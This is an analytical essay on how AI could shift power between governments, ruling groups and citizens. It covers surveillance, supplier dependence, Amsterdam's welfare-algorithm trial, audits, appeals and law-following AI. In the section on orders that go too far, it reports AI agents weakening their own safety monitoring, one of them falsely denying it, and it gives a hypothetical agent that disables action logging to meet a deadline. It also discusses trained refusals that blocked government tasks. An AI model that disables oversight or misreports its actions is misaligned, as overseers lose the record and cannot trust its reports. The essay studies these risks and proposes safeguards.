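A government can also lose power to the people it governs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2019 that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", and one that is too weak to govern becomes an "absent Leviathan". In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

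*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the power of states and societies through history. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor. China leaves it for state dominance after 1949 and Iran after 1979, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo stays low on both measures. The scores match Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but this is weak confirmation because the models had probably been trained on writing about their book. A government also couldn't use the scores to work out how much automation would be too much.

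AI strengthens the state mainly by making it cheaper to watch people. Many American drivers roll slowly past stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but the police can overlook it. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them, and Tesla recalled it in 2022 after the road safety agency objected. If software recorded every car, an agency could punish every rolling stop, but the public may have tolerated such a strict rule only because the police did not fully enforce it. Bullock and colleagues also see an advantage in strict enforcement, which would expose bad laws and might lead legislators to repeal them.

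People can also use AI to hide from the state. It could help them set up complicated financial structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government agency could track. Similarly, after electronic payments made untaxed business easier for governments to see, Bitcoin gave money launderers a new way to hide.

A government could become despotic towards some people and nearly absent for others at the same time. An employee with one job and one bank account might become easier to monitor, while a rich company or a criminal gang with good AI became harder to monitor. This combination is hard to show on a map that gives each country a single position.

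### Knowing what the machines are doing

Winning an election or carrying out a coup would give a ruling group formal authority. Effective control would also require truthful information, the skill to judge results, systems that obey, a way to switch off or replace those systems, and unity among the group's members.

A small group would struggle to check more than a small fraction of an automated state's decisions. Suppose 20 people run a state whose systems make a million decisions a day. If each of them spent ten hours a day checking decisions, at ten minutes each, they could examine 1,200 a day, or about one in 830. A random sample of that size would be enough to measure an ordinary error rate.

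Checking a sample of decisions would be nearly useless for finding something rare. If a supplier had set the system to favour its friends in ten decisions a day, the group would come across one about every 12 weeks, and somebody would still have to recognise it. The group could tell other AI systems to search all million decisions, but it would need to know whether it could trust those systems. A free press and independent courts would help a lot, but a group that had silenced them would be as poorly informed as the absolute monarch Weber described.

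Judging results also requires people who know the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills once they believe machines will take over the job, even before the machines can do it. A government could then run out of people able to judge its software without dismissing any of them. The ruling group could avoid this by paying people to keep skills that the state hardly uses, but the spending would look wasteful until the state needed those skills.

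### Orders that go further than anyone meant

An AI system can disobey an order by interpreting it too broadly as well as by refusing it. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too persistently, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

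Suppose an interior minister tells an agent to clear 40,000 asylum files by Friday. The software that logs the agent's actions is slowing it down, so the agent switches the logging off and finishes on time. It needs no ambition to do this. The minister gets the result she asked for but loses the record of how the agent reached it. If the agent also denies touching the logs, she may never look for the gap.

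Two cases are too few to show how often agents behave like this, and OpenAI did find both. But OpenAI built these agents and should understand them better than a ministry that buys them would. The cases are a reason to doubt that a ruling group could assume its systems would obey just because they had no interests of their own.

Rulers have traditionally secured obedience with rewards, threats and appeals to loyalty. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that even the harshest authoritarian state can't frighten an AI system into complying or appeal to its sense of honour or sacrifice. A government can test and retrain software instead, which may work better than threats. However, the engineers who retrain it would have the sort of power over the ruler that Chinese emperors gave to their chancellors and secretaries, and the ruling group would need some way to control them.

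### A supplier with conditions

Most governments would buy their AI from a company. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a system a government depends on could become a tool of "blackmail or ransom". The supplier could also go bankrupt or lose interest in the product. Even an honest and successful supplier may have its own views about how a government should use the system.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and in 2026 the company refused to relax them for the Pentagon. In February and March of that year, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered US federal agencies to stop using its products.

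On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Its ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the control that Anthropic kept over its product. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorised.

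Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges raised a further concern at the hearing in May. Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If the Pentagon feared that a supplier might deliberately change a model, it could choose another supplier. Switching would not remove the unpredictability, because other companies' models are also hard to predict.

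The ruling may not be final. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and in October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), it described the government's record as "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

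The best argument for the Pentagon is that a government can't plan a war around software that might refuse to work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer is right that such a supplier weakens a government's control of its own machinery.

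But the same restriction could protect citizens if a government ordered the system to spy on them. The supplier would then refuse in place of the clerks and soldiers whom AI had replaced. This protection is fragile because one company would be deciding for every user at once, voters did not choose its directors, and a government that is a large customer can put a lot of pressure on it or buy from a more willing supplier.

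The dispute also shows that replacing a system takes time. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company, but it also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A state that ran its payroll, tax collection and police on one system would find that system much harder to switch off. The state could run a downloadable model on its own computers, so that no supplier could withdraw it. It could also keep enough trained officials to do the work by hand in an emergency, but those officials could again refuse orders, and a ruling group might have automated the state to prevent such refusals.

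### Rivals inside the ruling group

Members of a ruling group often have more to fear from each other than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of them fell to coups by insiders, and far fewer to popular uprisings.

AI might make a ruling group more stable by reducing the number of generals and police chiefs who could plot against it. But it could also make the remaining members more dangerous to each other. An interior minister can't easily arrest a president today, because many other people command soldiers and guards. If one AI system directed all the soldiers and guards, whoever could change its instructions could remove the rest of the group overnight, and each member would have a reason to do so first.

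The group could require, say, three of its five members to approve any change to the instructions. An engineer would have to put that rule into the software, and each member would need to be able to confirm that it worked. Members who could not agree on such an arrangement might prefer to keep human officers in important posts because they didn't trust each other with the machines, and this could preserve some of the people who are able to refuse orders.

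### Four reasons for doubt, and the replies

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that a country's institutions would keep each other in check. Agencies guard their powers, companies compete for contracts and courts overrule ministers, as the California court did in August. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can also use their influence on each other to do harm, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. They add that the pressure to replace people affects every institution, so the courts and the press might weaken at the same time as the ministries they watch. This is plausible, but institutions don't automate at the same speed. A parliament that saw the danger could require courts to keep human judges for much longer than tax offices kept human assessors.

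A second objection is that AI would help the overseers as well as the government. An auditor could have AI read every file instead of a sample, and Schmitz and Bryson think well-designed systems could make agencies more transparent than they are now. Bullock and colleagues cite Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections to posts. Its published algorithm favours notes supported by people on different sides of politics. But overseers need both AI about as good as the government's and access to government records, which a ruling group could refuse.

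Governments may also adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud detection model identified companies that inspectors confirmed were fake. The department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear process for doing so. But they reply that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Delay is a fairly good defence against a sudden seizure of power, since plotters can't replace an army that still consists mostly of people. It is less useful against a gradual loss of influence, which could take decades and never give citizens an obvious moment to object.

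The last objection is that leaders want to keep power and would stop automating if they felt they were losing it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that leaders could safely stop, because a state that kept people in charge might fall behind rivals that did not. Authoritarian leaders who justify their rule by economic growth would be under particular pressure to continue. *Algorithmic A-Legality* suggests that AI could put these leaders in a difficult position, because it may raise output while reducing the value of their people's work, and arrests would not remove the cause of the resulting discontent.

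Leaders might also fail to notice that they were losing control if every report they received was reassuring. Even if they did notice, their desire for control would protect citizens from the AI but not from the leaders themselves. A president determined to stay in charge has a strong reason to test the government's AI, keep a second supplier and make sure that somebody can switch the systems off, but no such reason to keep officials who might refuse an order or to let voters choose a replacement.

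## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

A president who wants to stay in charge will fund some safeguards without being asked. Citizens usually have to push for the others, so it matters which ones work. There is less evidence that these safeguards work than one might expect, given how many laws and guidelines recommend them.

### Approval before use

Green thinks most reviewers can't do the job that oversight policies give them, and would put the main check before adoption, when an agency would have to justify the system in writing. Green would forbid some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

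Under Green's 2022 proposal, an agency would not use an untrustworthy algorithm in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of a decision that needs little discretion, and Green accepts that too much human involvement in such a decision could make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them. The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public, which is quick, and then with its own staff. No policy required such tests when Green wrote.

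The public or an elected body would then have to approve the system. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on the proposed uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting.

This would make managers answer for the systems they choose. But Green does not report how the Cambridge council has voted or whether its approval kept out bad tools. Councillors also depend on the department's report, so they have a verification gap too. Their approval could make a faulty tool look legitimate, an effect Green criticizes in human oversight. Approval would also need to lapse when the supplier changes the system substantially, or the city might use a model the council never approved.

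### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Smart Check more thoroughly than most governments test their systems. It was meant to take over caseworkers' job of choosing which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve bank records and home visits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, but not their gender, nationality or age.

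Amsterdam had to decide what "fair" meant. The table shows how its first model treated two groups, as reported in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

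On most of these measures, the model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

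In a first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers changed the weight given to different past cases in training, and most of the gap disappeared. They also tested the caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

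The city then ran about 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

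The city's own account is more favorable to the model. openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the city's projects, reports that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so there was nothing to compare it with.

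The pilot may also have been too small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is about 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike.

Even so, the trial raised doubts that the checks on paper had not. The city's data protection officer, its privacy commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, still lists fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among the model's advantages, although it marks the system as out of use.

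When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The trial would have been better if the city had set the passing mark in advance and applied it to both the caseworkers and the model.

### Random audits and planted errors

A trial shows how a system behaved for a few months. After the trial, the agency can have people decide a random sample of cases again and compare the results. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 random files contain no error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agency that finds no errors in 300 files can therefore be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 10,000 errors in a million decisions.

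The table assumes that each check takes half an hour and finds any error there is.

| Files checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Possible errors in a million decisions | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 15,000 |

A system can have a low average error rate and still fail most of a small group. If it wrongly assesses all 1,000 people who have two employers, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 from the million will include none of them. An agency that suspects such a problem should sample that group separately, and 30 files would be plenty.

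The auditors have to work from the original file. If the software misread a payslip of €1,200 as €2,100, an auditor who starts from its summary will find that the arithmetic is correct and miss the error. Auditors should also reach their own answer before seeing the machine's, which is practical if they check only a sample of cases. Niu wants systems to record which documents they leave out, with a standard reason for each. Auditors could use that record to notice, for example, that a system regularly dropped doctors' letters.

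Auditors miss errors too, so a sample in which they find none is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Their ordinary work doesn't show what share of errors they catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. A reviewer who never overrules the machine may be working with one that is rarely wrong, or may have stopped checking its decisions.

Managers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting files they know to be wrong. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they then find six errors in 300 real files, the best estimate is that those files contained ten. Managers also need to plant files they know to be correct, to measure how often reviewers change a correct decision to a wrong one. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

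Somebody has to make the planted errors realistic and stop them from reaching a real claimant. Experiments such as the one with doctors and AI-drafted messages show that the method can expose weak review. There is less evidence that regular testing makes government reviewers better.

Niu also wants the people who judge a system's safety to be independent of the team trying to improve its scores. Niu says these evaluators should have the power to delay the system's release, and a record of when they have used that power.

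### Appeals and notice

Citizens sometimes know things that no auditor could find in the file. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in American public benefits from two advocacy organisations, points out that when software matches records from several databases, the claimant is best placed to see that one of the records belongs to somebody else.

People who claim these benefits are generally entitled to notice of a decision, reasons for it, and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that in practice, notices are often vague or contradictory, and claimants often have no lawyer. Agencies sometimes keep the software's workings secret as intellectual property. Hearing officers often defer to the system, or have no other basis for a decision because the system's score has replaced the older criteria.

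Figures on how often people appeal against automated decisions, and how often they win, are hard to find. Some of the most useful come from Michigan, where appeals left many wrong fraud findings in place. Few appeals upheld the fraud finding, but the unemployment agency's later review reversed more than 40,000 findings that no one had appealed.

A low number of appeals is weak evidence that an office makes few mistakes. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions, 50 people appeal and 25 of them win. The office may have made 50 mistakes, in which case half of the people affected won an appeal, or 5,000, in which case one in 200 did. It can find out which only by auditing decisions that nobody appealed.

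*Automatically disadvantaged*, from the Max Planck Society, describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change participants' basic opposition to it.

A government could make appeals more powerful by reopening every similar case when one person wins. Under Robodebt, the department corrected only the winners' files. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that an agency consider presuming claimants eligible when it can't oversee its system in time and decisions are late. The agency would then bear the cost of its own delay, and some ineligible people would get paid.

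### Oversight from purchase to retirement

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients and their advocates, the staff who use an AI system, and its developers to be involved from the time an agency first considers AI until it retires the system. They also want recipients to be paid for their time, without the money counting against their benefits, and to have at least the power to demand information.

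The agency would look for patterns as well as check individual decisions. If a system regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours of home care, managers should correct the system so that caseworkers don't have to notice and fix the same mistake in every file. If staff suddenly start overruling the system less often, managers should find out why.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that the cost of all this will probably offset some of the savings an agency hopes for. Their recommendations are sensible but mostly untested, and they concede that research doesn't yet show which forms of oversight suit benefits offices or what training the staff need.

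Amsterdam's experience supports their argument about formal powers. The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to abandon Smart Check, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables, including age, and carried on. Members of the elected city council first heard about the pilot the month it was due to start.

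In February 2024 the Municipality of Amsterdam (2024) withdrew the ordinance behind the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly. Until it had a replacement, the city would still consult organisations representing recipients, but no ordinance would require it to.

### Staff who can take over

Amsterdam could abandon its algorithm because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want every agency to be able to switch quickly to a process run only by people. Schmitz and Bryson likewise want offices to keep enough employees to handle a crisis and preserve institutional knowledge.

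An agency doesn't need enough staff to replace the whole system. Suppose software decides 10,000 new claims a week, and the office keeps 20 assessors who can each decide 50 a week by hand. If the software failed, the office could keep paying existing recipients the previous month's amount while the assessors handled the most urgent tenth of the new claims.

The assessors would need to practise working without the system, perhaps one day a month. They might discover that nobody can open the original documents any more, or that a form exists only inside the software. The office could then run the same claims through the system and compare the answers, so the day would also serve as an audit. There is little direct evidence on how much practice is enough.

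### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An automated office may have few people left who could refuse an illegal instruction. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law. Under this proposal, as restated in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an agent should reject an illegal action even when the action would serve the person giving the orders. The idea comes from the law on human agents, who have their own duty to obey the law so that an employer can't profit by having an employee break it.

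*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents follow the law before entrusting them with power. A tester could order agents in a simulated office to destroy files that a court had demanded, and count how many carried out the order. Developers can already build in some refusals, since Claude's restrictions have stopped it from doing tasks for American government users. However, those restrictions came from a company's policy, and OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring, which shows that an agent may misjudge what it is allowed to do.

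But somebody has to decide what the law means. An agent running Robodebt might have refused to average incomes if it had followed the government lawyers who doubted this was legal. It might equally have relied on the cabinet paper, which stated that no new legislation was needed. A law-abiding agent also offers no protection against a harsh law. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, it would have followed the highest administrative court and demanded full repayment.

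If the ministry's lawyers interpret the law, a minister who can replace them can get round the refusal. If the AI's supplier interprets it, a private company is acting as a court. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. It suggests designing systems to use accepted methods of legal reasoning, so that they follow the spirit of the law as well as the letter.

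A reasonable compromise would be for agents to refuse only when the law is clear, for instance when a court has forbidden the action, and to send doubtful cases to an independent lawyer or judge. An agent that made a million decisions a year and referred one in 1,000 would send 1,000 cases a year. A few lawyers could handle them, though not always quickly enough for a claimant who needs money that week.

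### The case for good design

Schmitz and Bryson accept many of these dangers but reject the conclusion that governments should avoid AI. They blame poor design when nobody is accountable for what software does. They mainly argue that officials don't need to understand a system's internal workings to check whether it works. If AI marks where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it was right. Managers already supervise departments this way, without knowing everything that happens in them. Software can also record each step automatically, which could make its decisions easier to inspect than those a clerk made without writing down the reasons.

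Schmitz and Bryson would assign responsibility only to people who are free to act and have something to lose. They would introduce AI only where it harmed neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability of the state. They think this is often possible, because most public offices are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

This is a convincing account of what governments could build, but it is more doubtful that they will build it. An agency that automates to spend less on reviewers, as Australia's did under Robodebt, has the same reason to spend less on auditors. Niu expects pressure for speed to eliminate pauses for thought unless regulations or purchasing rules require them.

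That reply is stronger against some safeguards than others. Reading a million files for half an hour each would take 500,000 hours, while auditing 3,000 of them would take 1,500 hours, or 0.3% as long. A legal duty to audit could survive a budget cut because it takes so little time, but twenty assessors who rarely assess anything are much easier to cut.

Schmitz and Bryson also warn that a hostile new government or an invading army might quickly turn a well-designed, efficient bureaucracy against the population. They suggest testing for this in advance by having people look for ways to misuse the bureaucracy.

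### Whose control each safeguard protects

Most of these safeguards can help both leaders and citizens, but citizens usually need something extra that leaders have less reason to provide.

| Safeguard | What leaders gain | What citizens also need |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Agencies that have to test their systems | An elected body that can say no |
| Trials, audits and planted errors | Knowledge of where the machinery fails | Independent testers and published results |
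| Notice and appeals | News of errors that staff missed | Clear reasons and a judge who doesn't rely on the same system |
| Retained staff | The ability to switch a system off | Staff who can refuse an order without losing their jobs |
| Law-following AI | Protection against misuse by subordinates | An interpreter of the law whom leaders can't dismiss |

The two interests conflict most openly when staff or software refuse a minister's order. Both should resist an illegal order. But if the software relied on an outdated reading of the law, it would also resist an elected minister who lawfully raised benefits, and the voters who wanted the increase would lose too. Fast access to a court would help in both cases.

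A minister may welcome a private audit showing that 3% of decisions are wrong, but be much less happy to see that result in a newspaper. If the audit stays private, though, citizens have to trust the minister to act on it.

Records of what staff do can also harm citizens. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to track when, why and for whom staff change the system's decisions, partly to catch prejudice. The same records would show a minister which caseworkers were lenient, much as written explanations can identify dissenting judges in China. An agency could give the names to independent auditors and only the totals to managers, but then managers wouldn't know which caseworkers needed more training.
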